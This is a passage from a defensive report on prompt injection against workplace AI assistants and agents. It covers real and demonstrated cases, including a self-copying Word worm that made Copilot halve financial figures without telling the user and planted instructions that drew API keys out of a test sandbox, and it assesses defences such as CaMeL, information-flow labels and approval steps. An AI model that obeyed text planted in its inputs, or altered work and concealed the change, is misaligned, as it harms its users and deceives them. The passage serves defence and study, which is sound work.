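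Brodt and colleagues also list attacks that spread between agents in one system, or between coding agents through shared code repositories.

Morris II was a laboratory demonstration, but Måløy (2026) showed in *Context Collapse, Part 3* that similar copying worked in a widely used product, Copilot for Word. The attacker shares a document containing hidden instructions, and an employee uses it as source material for a report. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in the report and copied the hidden instructions into it.

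TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Copilot mentioned neither change. The employee did not have to select the poisoned file, because Copilot could find it while searching the employee's OneDrive. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack kept spreading after the original file was gone, because each new document carried the instructions.

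The worm spreads only when someone uses Copilot to draft or edit another document with the poisoned file in its input, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. Its growth therefore depends on how often people reuse the file and how often the model copies the instructions. Suppose employees use each poisoned document in three later drafts. If the model copies the instructions half the time, each document produces an average of 1.5 new poisoned documents and the worm grows. If it copies them a quarter of the time, the average is 0.75 and the worm eventually dies out. A filter could therefore prevent an outbreak even if it fails too often to protect individual employees.

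Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft blocked the original wording and later moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy reworded the instructions, and they worked again, even on GPT-5.6. When Måløy published on 28 July, Willison (2026) noted that no fix covered the whole class of attack. Microsoft advises customers to be careful with unknown content and to review what Copilot writes. A careful reader might notice the halved figures but would probably miss the copied instructions, which are in white text on a white page.

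### How far the comparison with malware holds

People who defend against malware assume that some will get in and plan for what it could do next. Companies can do the same for an assistant by checking whether it has a memory, can fetch web pages, or writes text that other assistants read. This is useful because most defences against promptware concentrate on the first two stages. Brodt and colleagues count only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

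Comparing promptware to malware can mislead defenders about how reliably an attack works. A computer runs a malicious program's instructions as written, whereas promptware works only if the model complies. In rare cases, Copilot inspected the ChatMate researchers' disguised code and declined to run it. Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, transferred $47,000 only on the 482nd attempt.

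An attack with five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, works about one time in three. Real steps may not be independent, because a model that follows the first instruction may be more likely to follow the rest. Attackers can also try again. The number of stages does not reliably indicate the damage either, since the Freysa theft covered only three.

Antivirus software can search for known malicious code, but promptware's planted instructions have no fixed wording to search for. A model update might disable a planted instruction that nobody has found, and a later update might make it work again. If a suspicious document has no effect in testing, investigators still can't assume it is harmless.

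Some attacks combine promptware with ordinary hacking. ChatMate began with hidden text, but its connection to the attacker depended on a conventional software flaw, which Microsoft could patch. The Word worm relied on the model's behaviour and still worked after two attempted fixes. In two other cases in the kill chain study, researchers used planted text to get Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin to run code, then installed conventional malware. After that, the attacker no longer needed the model to comply, and defenders could look for the malware with their usual tools.

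## What real intrusions show, and how they compare with credential theft

Attackers still rely on credential theft, even as some attack embedded AI systems. In most of the intrusions that investigators have described in detail, the attackers began with a stolen password, token or key, or with tampered software. A few attackers did get an AI system to give them something valuable, which in the clearest cases was more keys.

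Published accounts mix different kinds of evidence, which makes it hard to say how often these attacks happen. A researcher who breaks into a test account has shown that an attack is possible. Hidden instructions on a public web page show that somebody has tried one. Only an intrusion with a confirmed loss shows that an attack worked on a real victim.

### What demonstrations can establish

Most of what is known about hijacking comes from demonstrations. Nobody has reported criminal use of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. The kill chain study covers 36 cases, at least 21 of them multi-stage according to its abstract. These cases combine research with real incidents, so they don't measure how often criminals attack this way.

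Researchers are still demonstrating attacks on newer models. PromptArmor's benchmark *FrontierBreach* gives models long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether an attack leads to data theft, ransomware or other harm. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and says no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on that model. These results are evidence that current models remain vulnerable to well-prepared attackers, but not that such attackers are active.

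Tests on companies' own systems are closer to real intrusions. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes tests the firm's consultants ran for clients in 2025. In one, the model followed text inside an image that the page displayed at single-pixel size. In another, the testers used a flaw in access permissions to save a prompt in someone else's user profile, and the agent then emailed private data to the testers every time that person logged in. The clients had invited these attacks, but the weaknesses were in applications that businesses had built or bought.

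### Planted instructions on the public web

Surveys of the web come closest to counting attempts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Almost all the addresses came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, where about one page in 124,000 contained such an instruction.

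Few of these looked like attempts to steal from a company. About 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,500 to improve or damage somebody's reputation. The most common was a request for random numbers. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, which suggests that most site owners had copied the text.

The researchers also tested the instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. At worst, smaller models followed them 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main article, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

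Google searched the same archive and described similar results on its security blog in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, and a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data. Few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful or hundreds.

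Forcepoint, a security company, published its own examples in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. At one page in 124,000, these traps are still rare.

These surveys are inconclusive about company assistants. Both began with known phrases, and the EchoLeak email contained none. More importantly, an attacker who wants a company's files would put the text in an email, a support ticket or a shared document, where outside researchers can't see it.

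There is much less public evidence from email. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) mentions one phishing message with hidden text meant to confuse the AI system that sorted suspicious mail. The attacker wanted to get past a filter, not to take data through an assistant. CrowdStrike judged that such techniques had not yet shown "consistent effectiveness at scale". In August, however, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents in this way.

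### What CrowdStrike counted at 90 organisations

The most widely repeated figure on real attacks comes from a press release. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in February that adversaries had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025 to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks* repeated the claim in almost the same words. A reader could reasonably take it to mean that AI assistants at 90 companies had each followed instructions in an outsider's email.

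The full report instead describes a supply-chain attack. In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. When a developer installed one, its code looked for AI coding tools on the computer, such as Claude or Gemini, and gave them a prompt. CrowdStrike says it responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. The figure therefore counts customers affected by the attack, whether or not they had an AI tool and whether or not the tool followed the prompt.

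The attacker's program was already running with the developer's access and started the AI tool itself, so this was not indirect prompt injection either. The program could have searched the computer without any AI, and it did so for the most valuable items.

Two security companies could measure what the AI tools contributed because the malware posted its results in public GitHub repositories under the victims' accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found an AI tool on about half of the victims' machines. Claude refused almost a quarter of its requests. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could open stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. Overall, the AI tools helped take data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

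GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) gives lower figures from an earlier look at the same leak. It found AI tools on a third of the machines, and only 95 of the 366 targeted tools wrote the list of files that the attacker wanted. If CrowdStrike's customers resembled the victims in these two samples, an AI tool followed the attacker's instructions at between 8 and 22 of the 90. The number could be higher, since a company with several infected computers gave the attacker several chances.

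| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Credentials leaked in the first phase | More than 2,000 |
| Files taken with the help of AI tools | More than 20,000 |
| Valid credentials in those files | Fewer than 100 |
| Cryptocurrency thefts that Wiz observed | None |

The malware's ordinary code directly took most of the credentials, including GitHub tokens. The attacker then used those tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. This second phase was plain credential theft and did far more damage than the AI search.

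### The campaign of 200,000 requests

CrowdStrike's next large figure, from August 2026, is also easy to misread. As an example of attackers abusing companies' language models, CrowdStrike reported a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. On its blog, CrowdStrike calls the campaign "LLMJacking", which means running a model through somebody else's account so that they get the bill.

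The blog mentions a large financial and operational impact but gives no sum, and it doesn't say that the attackers obtained any company data. An intruder who wanted an assistant to find a few contracts would need only a handful of requests. Such a high volume makes more sense for someone who wants computing power to use or resell.

In an earlier experiment, CrowdStrike left working credentials in a public GitHub repository as bait. In one instance, a thief used them to see what the account contained and then tried to run a Claude model in seven cloud regions. Using stolen credentials to gain access to a model is newer than credential theft itself.

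### Where an AI system did hand something over

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains the best evidence of real losses through planted instructions. It describes a Russian-speaking criminal, tracked as GTG-50020, who broke into hotel booking and financial technology companies before targeting a company that sells AI services. The criminal planted instructions in the company's evaluation sandbox, an environment for running automated tests. The sandbox then disclosed the credentials it held, including the company's working keys for several AI providers.

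With those keys, the criminal could keep attacking the company and others at the company's expense. A follow-on campaign used much the same method against about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these attempts succeeded. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach one failed.

Anthropic also reports that several other attackers used prompt injection to extract working keys from services built on LiteLLM, the package that TeamPCP had compromised by other means. It doesn't name the victims or give a count. These are still confirmed losses from systems in commercial use, and they depended on an AI system following an outsider's instructions.

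In two other confirmed attacks on AI products, the fault lay in the software around the model, as it did in the Salesloft Drift thefts. From April 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building agents, to steal credentials and install ransomware. Later that year, someone published a fake copy of an MCP server for the email service Postmark, which forwarded users' messages to the attacker. CrowdStrike lists both as threats to AI systems.

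None of these accounts describes a company losing its mail, files or customer records because its AI assistant followed instructions in an outsider's text. In the closest cases, attackers used prompt injection to hijack an AI system and steal credentials.

This fits Google Threat Intelligence Group's judgement in May 2026 that attackers had not broken the core security of leading models and relied on supply-chain methods. That judgement is narrow, because an attacker doesn't need to break a model's security if the company has connected the model to both strangers' text and valuable keys. Google also makes leading models, so it has a reason to call them "highly resilient". It warns that intruders could use a company's own AI to find and remove sensitive data at scale, but this is a forecast, and Google gives no example of it happening in an intrusion.

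### Credential theft is still growing

CrowdStrike has recorded a rising number of attacks on logins, which might be expected to level off if attackers were moving from logins to assistants. Abuse of valid accounts made up 35% of the cloud incidents the company recorded in 2025. In the first half of 2026, it saw twice as many intrusions through telephone scams as in the previous six months. Monthly attempts at device-code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page and so logs in the attacker's device, rose fifteenfold. In one case, a group went from taking over an account to stealing data in less than five minutes.

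Anthropic says it disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys that developers had left inside. The same operator had a second system that gathered stolen GitHub tokens. These two systems provided the initial access for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to the operator.

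One affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

The AI agents in these intrusions belonged to the attackers. AI has made it easier to find keys, test them and work out what they give access to, so criminals have less reason to abandon credential theft. A working key is also more predictable than a hijacked assistant, which may refuse.

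News reports can blur the difference between attacks carried out by AI and attacks on a company's own AI. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The breach may be a milestone in automated hacking, but it is not a case of a company's own assistant being used against it.

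Anthropic's account covers only criminals who used Claude and whom Anthropic caught, and the company chose the most notable cases. It could miss someone who sends a single hostile email to a company's assistant, since that may require no help from Claude. Still, Anthropic could watch the attackers work, so its finding doesn't depend on whether the victims kept good records.

### The case that this is a new route

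People who defend this view argue that companies have built their defences around the login, which a hijacked assistant has already passed. This argument doesn't require hijacking to be common. Passkeys would have stopped many of the telephone scams, but they can't stop an assistant from being hijacked by an email it reads on an employee's behalf. If companies adopt passkeys widely, logins will become harder to steal, and attackers will have more reason to use a route that doesn't need one.

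Removing unnecessary permissions doesn't prevent this kind of attack either. An auditor who checked the account of the pump maker's buyer would find nothing to remove, and the dishonest supplier's email would still work. This attack can succeed when everyone's access is correct, whereas in most older break-ins somebody gets access they should not have.

In the GTG-50020 case, once one set of planted instructions had worked, the criminal could try it on 30 companies in four days with small changes, whereas a phone scammer has to talk to each victim.

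### The case that it is an old access problem

Mandiant argues the opposite from its work inside companies, saying that the most pressing problems are rarely new attacks specific to AI. Companies often had no list of the AI systems they were running, no record of the software components inside them, and no scanner that could examine them. Employees could suddenly find sensitive files that had been carelessly shared over the years, because an AI assistant had made them searchable. This can cause harm without an attacker, and a company could have corrected the sharing before it bought the assistant.

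One client's application used an outside company's model, so the client had no model to steal or training data to poison, though its leaders worried about both. In another case, the real weakness was that developers had stored chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where anyone with access to the computer could read or change them.

Mandiant's attacks on clients' systems also support this reading. Several chatbots that looked up order numbers were open to SQL injection, the old database flaw that also exposed McKinsey's Lilli. Even the prompt that made an agent email private data at each login was planted through an ordinary permissions fault. Cosgrove (2026) states the general position in the title *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. On this view, the AI system is one more program with too much access, and security teams already know the remedies.

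The old-problem view better explains the losses so far, nearly all of which came from stolen keys, tampered packages and neglected software flaws. A company with limited money should address these first. But the view goes too far if it implies that good access control would eliminate hijacking, because a correctly configured assistant can still be a confused deputy. Hardy described that fault in 1988, but most companies are new to defending against it.

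### Why the count may be too low

A company can report an attack only if it notices one. Mandiant found that security teams often did not understand the parts of an AI system or know what behaviour to watch for. If the log shows only that the buyer's assistant opened three price lists, an investigator has no reason to look for an email that caused the assistant to open them. The company may learn that a rival knows its prices and suspect an employee.

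Even conspicuous attacks can go unnoticed by their victims. Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose secrets the Nx attack had published on GitHub for anyone to read. The vast majority said that this was the first they had heard of it. A quiet theft through an assistant would leave fewer clues.

Investigators may also misclassify a hijacking. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent reveal a cloud key, and a thief uses the key a week later from another country. That use triggers an alert, the company replaces the key, and the incident goes into the statistics as credential theft. The GTG-50020 thefts could easily have looked like this to the victims.

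The growing number of agents makes attacks harder to find. CrowdStrike says activity by AI agents now produces many more leads for its threat hunters to check, and that ordinary agent behaviour is hard to tell from an attack. Its blog says agents produce 2.5 times more leads than manual activity, but its press release says leads from agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of leads from people. Neither figure is a count of attacks.

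Poor records make the number of thefts more uncertain, but they don't show that it is high. Some thefts become known without any log, because criminals publish the data or demand a ransom. If gangs were regularly stealing the contents of mailboxes through assistants, some victims would probably have traced a leak back to one by now. Spies and dishonest competitors, who have no reason to announce a theft, could stay hidden for much longer.

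### Why vendors may overstate it

Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike's press release for its February report includes the slogan "Prompts are the New Malware", while the report says that prompt injection had not yet worked consistently at scale. The report also contained the detailed account, but the claim about 90 organisations spread more widely without it.

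PromptArmor also sells AI security, so it benefits commercially from a benchmark that every leading model fails. That doesn't make its results wrong, but a high success rate may reflect the effort put into the attacks, and customers should ask how many attempts each success took.

Companies can also have a commercial interest in playing down the risks of AI systems. Mandiant sells assessments of the basic weaknesses that it says matter most, and it belongs to Google, which wants companies to trust its models. Anthropic stresses that GTG-50020 stole keys from Anthropic's customers and never entered Anthropic's own systems. These accounts deserve the most weight where they give details that don't help the seller, such as CrowdStrike's admission about prompt injection or Anthropic's report that attackers had run their operations on Claude.

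## Limiting what a hijacked AI system can reach and send

A company that lets an assistant read outside mail should expect some planted instructions to get past both the filter and the model's training. It can still limit the damage by denying the assistant access to files an attacker would want, or by blocking the ways those files could be sent out. These controls make the assistant less useful, because it needs much of the same access to do its job.

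### Why filters cannot carry the defence alone

Companies often start with a filter that looks for malicious text, because they can add one without changing the assistant. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that vendors tend to advertise these filters as catching about 95% of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

A filter may also be unable to tell from a request's wording whether to allow it. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that a manager and an outsider could both email an employee the same request for a project's revenue, even though only the manager is allowed to have the figure.

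Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, first tested 935 attacks that give an agent instructions. Only 0.2% succeeded against an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no defence beyond the model's training. The researchers then wrote 108 attacks that pass off the attacker's text as facts the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment, without giving any instructions. Of these, 49.1% succeeded.

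Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that anyone can download, flagged 326 of the older attacks and none of the new ones. Another filter, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 of the 108 new attacks pass. It sent the other 14 to a person for review, but gave the right reason for only one.

A filter still stops copied attacks cheaply, and a company can learn from its alerts that someone is attempting an attack. But the company should choose its other controls on the assumption that the filter will miss some attacks.

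### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can use planted text to steal data only if the AI system has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The table shows what happens when the pump maker removes each part from the assistant that reads and answers suppliers' mail for its buyer.

| Removed | Why the theft fails | Work the company loses |
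|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant can't open the rivals' quotations | It can't compare prices or use past correspondence |
| Untrusted content | The assistant never reads the supplier's planted text | Someone has to read outside mail and copy the figures across |
| A way out | The prices get no further than the buyer's screen | The buyer has to send replies herself, and the assistant can't look things up on the web |

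Which one to remove depends on the system's job. A chatbot on the pump maker's public website has to read strangers' messages and answer them, but it doesn't need internal files. An assistant that helps the directors plan a takeover needs those files, but could manage without outside email or the web.

The test is harder to apply when employees connect several tools. A mailbox alone supplies all three ingredients, because strangers can write to it, it holds private messages, and the AI can send mail from it. Other tools supply one or two each, and Willison warns that MCP encourages people to mix them. A company that approves each connector separately may therefore allow a combination that nobody would have approved as a whole.

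Memory can also bring untrusted content and confidential data together over time. An assistant might save an instruction from a hostile web page on Monday and open confidential files on Tuesday. The company would have to treat the saved memory as untrusted, even though the assistant is no longer reading the page.

Willison found that vendors usually respond to a reported attack by closing the exit it used, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

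### Participant-aware access control

Most assistants check only whether the employee who asks is allowed to read a document. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a stricter rule, under which a document may influence an output only if every recipient of that output is allowed to read the document.

Suppose Alice, a sales manager at the pump maker, asks her assistant to draft a reply to Bob, a customer. Bob's email proposes a meeting, and also contains hidden instructions to look up the revenue from a project. Before the model receives any document, the software checks whether both Alice and Bob may read it:

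- Both can read Bob's earlier emails and Alice's answers, so the assistant may use them.
- Anyone can read the public product catalogue, so the assistant may use that too.
- Bob can't read the project's accounts, so the software leaves them out.
- Bob can't read the delivery schedule either, although he may have a good reason to ask when his pumps will arrive.

The software can ask Alice for consent to use the schedule if she reviews the draft, but it leaves the schedule out if the assistant sends replies unattended.

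The theft fails even if the model follows Bob's instructions exactly, because the model never receives the revenue figure. Alice might not have caught a leak by reading the draft, since Bhatt and colleagues show that a model can hide a number in an innocent-looking detail, such as a proposed meeting date.

The rule also improves on the one David C relayed, under which the buyer's assistant would lose access to the rivals' prices as soon as it read the supplier's email. The assistant may use every price in the comparison of quotations, because only the buyer reads it, but has to write the reply without the rivals' quotations, because the supplier reads that. The buyer can still ask for a lower price, but she has to add the request to the reply herself.

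An attack remains possible when the software's list of recipients is wrong. If Alice asks a question for her own use, she is the only recipient, and the rule lets the model read Bob's email alongside all her files. EchoLeak worked when users asked such questions, and the data left through an image request that no list of recipients would have included. The rule also doesn't stop an agent from deleting or altering records, and it relies on the company having shared its files correctly.

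The rule would mainly hamper correspondence with outsiders, who can open almost none of a company's files. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how often it would keep necessary information out of a reply. Microsoft already applies the principle in Copilot Tuning, a service that trains models on a company's documents, by giving each model only to people who may read everything it was trained on. This case is easier because administrators choose who has access once, rather than for every email.

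### How information-flow control works

Participant-aware access control limits what the model may read, while information-flow control limits what an agent may do after reading it. Software labels each piece of content by its source, keeps the labels attached as the agent copies and combines content, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels record whether the source is trusted and who may read the content.

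When an agent combines items a and b, the result is untrusted if either of them is. Only people who may read both may read the result, so R(result) = R(a) ∩ R(b). For the buyer's reply to the supplier, this works as follows:

1. The supplier's email enters the session with the label "untrusted, readable by the buyer and the supplier".
2. A rival's quotation enters with the label "untrusted, readable by the buyer and the rival".
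3. The model writes a reply after reading both, and the software labels it "untrusted, readable by the buyer".
4. The model asks to send the reply. The supplier isn't among the permitted readers, so the software refuses.

Ordinary code makes this check, so no wording in the supplier's email can change the result.

The trust half of the label protects against damage as well as theft. A company could forbid payments or deletions once untrusted content has entered a session, but applied strictly, that rule would leave an agent unable to do much after reading one outside email. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text under a name that the main model can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the main model needs information from the text, a second model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

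Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable policies, but some attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off, so hiding the text was not enough by itself. When the researchers enforced policies on both FIDES and a basic agent, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

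### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, which combines labels with a plan that planted text can't rewrite. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out its parts:

1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request, but no retrieved content, and writes a short program listing the tool calls to make.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each result with its sources and permitted readers.
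3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a "quarantined" model without tools reads the text and returns a value, such as a price.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

A planted instruction can corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the plan, and this stops many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that a plan for the task would never contain. In the other 47, the plan's own steps could be enough to carry out the attack. The buyer's request belongs with the 47, because any plan to compare quotations and answer the supplier already includes opening the rivals' prices and sending a message. In those cases, the defence depends on the labels and policies.

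In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the fixed plan alone, with no policies on the data. They split each AgentDojo job among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The gain varied widely by model. CaMeL cut the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, while the newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may just have been good at resisting this particular set of attacks.

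All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL passed from one agent to another. The first agent kept a stranger's text separate as data, but then included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, after which no attack in the test succeeded. Companies that chain agents together need to preserve the labels that distinguish instructions from data each time one agent passes a request to another.

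### The usefulness that companies lose

Writing a plan before the agent has read anything works well for a request such as "send this file to the finance team", but much less well for "deal with the tasks on my list", because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's fixed plan reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Sending instructions and data separately reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

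Adding policies causes a larger drop in the number of ordinary tasks agents can complete. Choi and colleagues ran their 108 new attacks against several defences, all with GPT-5.2, and separately measured how many ordinary tasks each agent could complete.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own training only | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Limits on each tool call | 22.2% | 81.4% |
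| CaMeL with strict label tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL's normal setting let 23.1% of the attacks through because a software fault dropped the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Garby and colleagues found further gaps, including one where a secret could affect whether the program took a step, so an attacker could learn something from the step's absence. These errors are in particular software and developers can correct them, but they show how easily a label can be lost.

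In their own banking test, Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the share of tasks completed with GPT-5.2 from 66.7% to 37.5%. They then built an agent called Randori, which can make an exception for a specific piece of untrusted data, but only while planning, before it reads any outside text. Randori completed 75% of the tasks with the same model. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The completion rates are rough because the test had only 16 tasks, but the gap suggests that much of the loss comes from rigid policies and that better design can recover it.

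Both of Randori's failures came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it listed. The attacker had replaced the contents with a different payment request. Labels can't prevent this, because the user had let whoever wrote the file decide what to pay. A company that lets an agent pay invoices straight from email has the same problem.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect because nearly every step depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a design like CaMeL kept up to 57% of such agents' performance. An attacker could still steer an agent from one branch of a legitimate plan to another by changing what the agent saw.

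*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that CaMeL assumes an honest request and correct policies, and that several permitted transfers can combine into a leak. Bhatt and colleagues object that Bob's attack on Alice would still work, because a number hidden in a reply can get round CaMeL's policies. Whether it would work depends on the policies. A policy against sending Bob anything derived from the accounts would block the reply, but it would also block an honest reply that the accounts had influenced.

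Companies may also struggle to adopt such a system. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues argue in *A2AS* (2025) that CaMeL adds delay and requires developers to restructure their applications. They are promoting their own framework, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that tracking information flow slows agents substantially. A company that buys a finished assistant can't rebuild it. Willison thinks people who connect ready-made tools can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta.

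### Narrow and short-lived permissions

Any company can limit an agent's access to what the current job requires. When the buyer asks for a comparison of seal quotations, the software could let her agent read only the folder of seal quotations, and only until the job ends. A planted instruction to fetch the budget would fail. The software has to set these limits from the buyer's request before the agent reads any outside text. Otherwise, an instruction planted in the supplier's email could cause the agent to be given access to the budget folder too.

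Narrow permissions don't protect data that the task needs, such as the rivals' prices in the folder. The middle row of Choi and colleagues' results is for Progent, a program that restricts which tools an agent may call and what details it may include in each call. Progent cut successful attacks by more than half and reduced usefulness by only about five points, but more than a fifth of the attacks still worked because no policy covered the detail that the attacker had changed.

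Short-lived tokens mainly help against theft. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it, whereas the stolen Drift tokens worked for days. Expiry does less against hijacking, because the software around the agent normally renews the token while the agent works. Ending the permission with the task is better, though a long task may then stop halfway until someone extends the permission.

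Deciding what access each job needs takes continuing work. Employees will tell administrators when an agent has too little access to function, but probably not when it has too much, so permissions tend to grow unless somebody reviews them.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

When an agent needs a key to use a service, a company can keep the key in a separate program, called a proxy, which receives the agent's request, checks it, adds the key and passes it to the service. The key never enters the model's input or the computer on which the agent runs code, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't make it reveal the key.

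This would have helped against the criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020, who used planted instructions to extract working keys from a company's test environment. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes a similar loss at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. An attacker hijacked the agent that sorted Cline's incoming bug reports, then stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious version. Sorting reports does not require direct or indirect access to those credentials.

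The hijacked agent can still send requests through the proxy for as long as the attack lasts, so the proxy has to limit which requests it accepts. The company also has to maintain the proxy, and tools that expect to find a key in a file will need changes.

Ordinary text can also contain secrets, such as the passwords in support cases and the login codes in mailboxes. The assistant's search could leave out messages with login codes, since hardly anyone needs an assistant to find an old code.

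### Restricting outbound connections

The software that runs an agent can block every outgoing connection except those on a list. This stops an attacker from sending data directly to an unlisted server and stops malicious code in a skill from fetching its next instructions. The restriction has to cover every place data can leave from, including the vendor's servers, which a firewall at the customer's office can't control.

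A list of permitted addresses protects data only if the addresses on it are safe, and both EchoLeak and ForcedLeak got data out through permitted addresses. Companies should list exact addresses where they can, test whether any of those addresses forwards requests, and check who owns each one. They should also restrict DNS lookups, which carried the data out in SalesBleed.

Even with a perfect list, an attacker can still use the permitted channels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, a planted instruction can make it include sensitive data in a plausible message. The dishonest supplier is a genuine business contact, so its address would be on the pump maker's list. Outbound restrictions work best for agents that deal with few outside parties, such as one that tests code and needs to reach only a package registry. An agent that researches new suppliers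 on the web could not do most of its work with a short list.

### Approval for irreversible actions

Companies that save approval prompts for rare and serious actions should require approval for actions they can't undo, such as making payments, permanently deleting records and creating administrators. Sending internal data to an outsider should also require approval, because the company can't take back what the recipient has learned.

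CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, can check an agent's plan for required approvals before the agent does anything. In one of their examples, a security agent may cut a computer off from the network only after the incident response team agrees. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan. If any path reaches the disconnection without an approval step, it rejects the plan and sends that path back to the model for repair. Checking the plan first also keeps a job from stopping at its last step and being left half-finished. However, CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops to check them.

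Requiring approval protects against an agent acting alone, but an attacker can still mislead the person who approves. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the agent asked permission before it ran a command, but its explanation repeated the attacker's false claim about who had recommended the fix. A better approval request would take its facts from the surrounding software instead of the model. It could show the buyer that a message is going to the supplier, that the message draws on two rivals' quotations, and that the session included the supplier's email. The person's answer must also come through a channel that the attacker can't write to, unlike ServiceNow's chat.

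Each approval delays the work, and an agent that runs overnight may have to wait until morning. A company can avoid some of that delay by making more actions reversible. If the file store keeps deleted contracts for 30 days, the agent can delete old ones without approval, and someone can restore any it should have kept.

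## What to record about AI activity

If an AI agent wrongly deletes a contract, an employee has to notice that it is missing before restoring it. To keep the agent from deleting another one, the company also has to find out why the agent deleted the first. Most logs don't show why, because they record logins and file reads but not what an AI system had read before it acted.

### Why ordinary logs miss these attacks

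If the pump maker's assistant leaks the rivals' prices, the company's logs show the buyer's usual login, files her account is allowed to open, and a message to a known supplier. Every entry is accurate and none is unusual. The logs don't show that the assistant read the supplier's email just before it opened the price lists.

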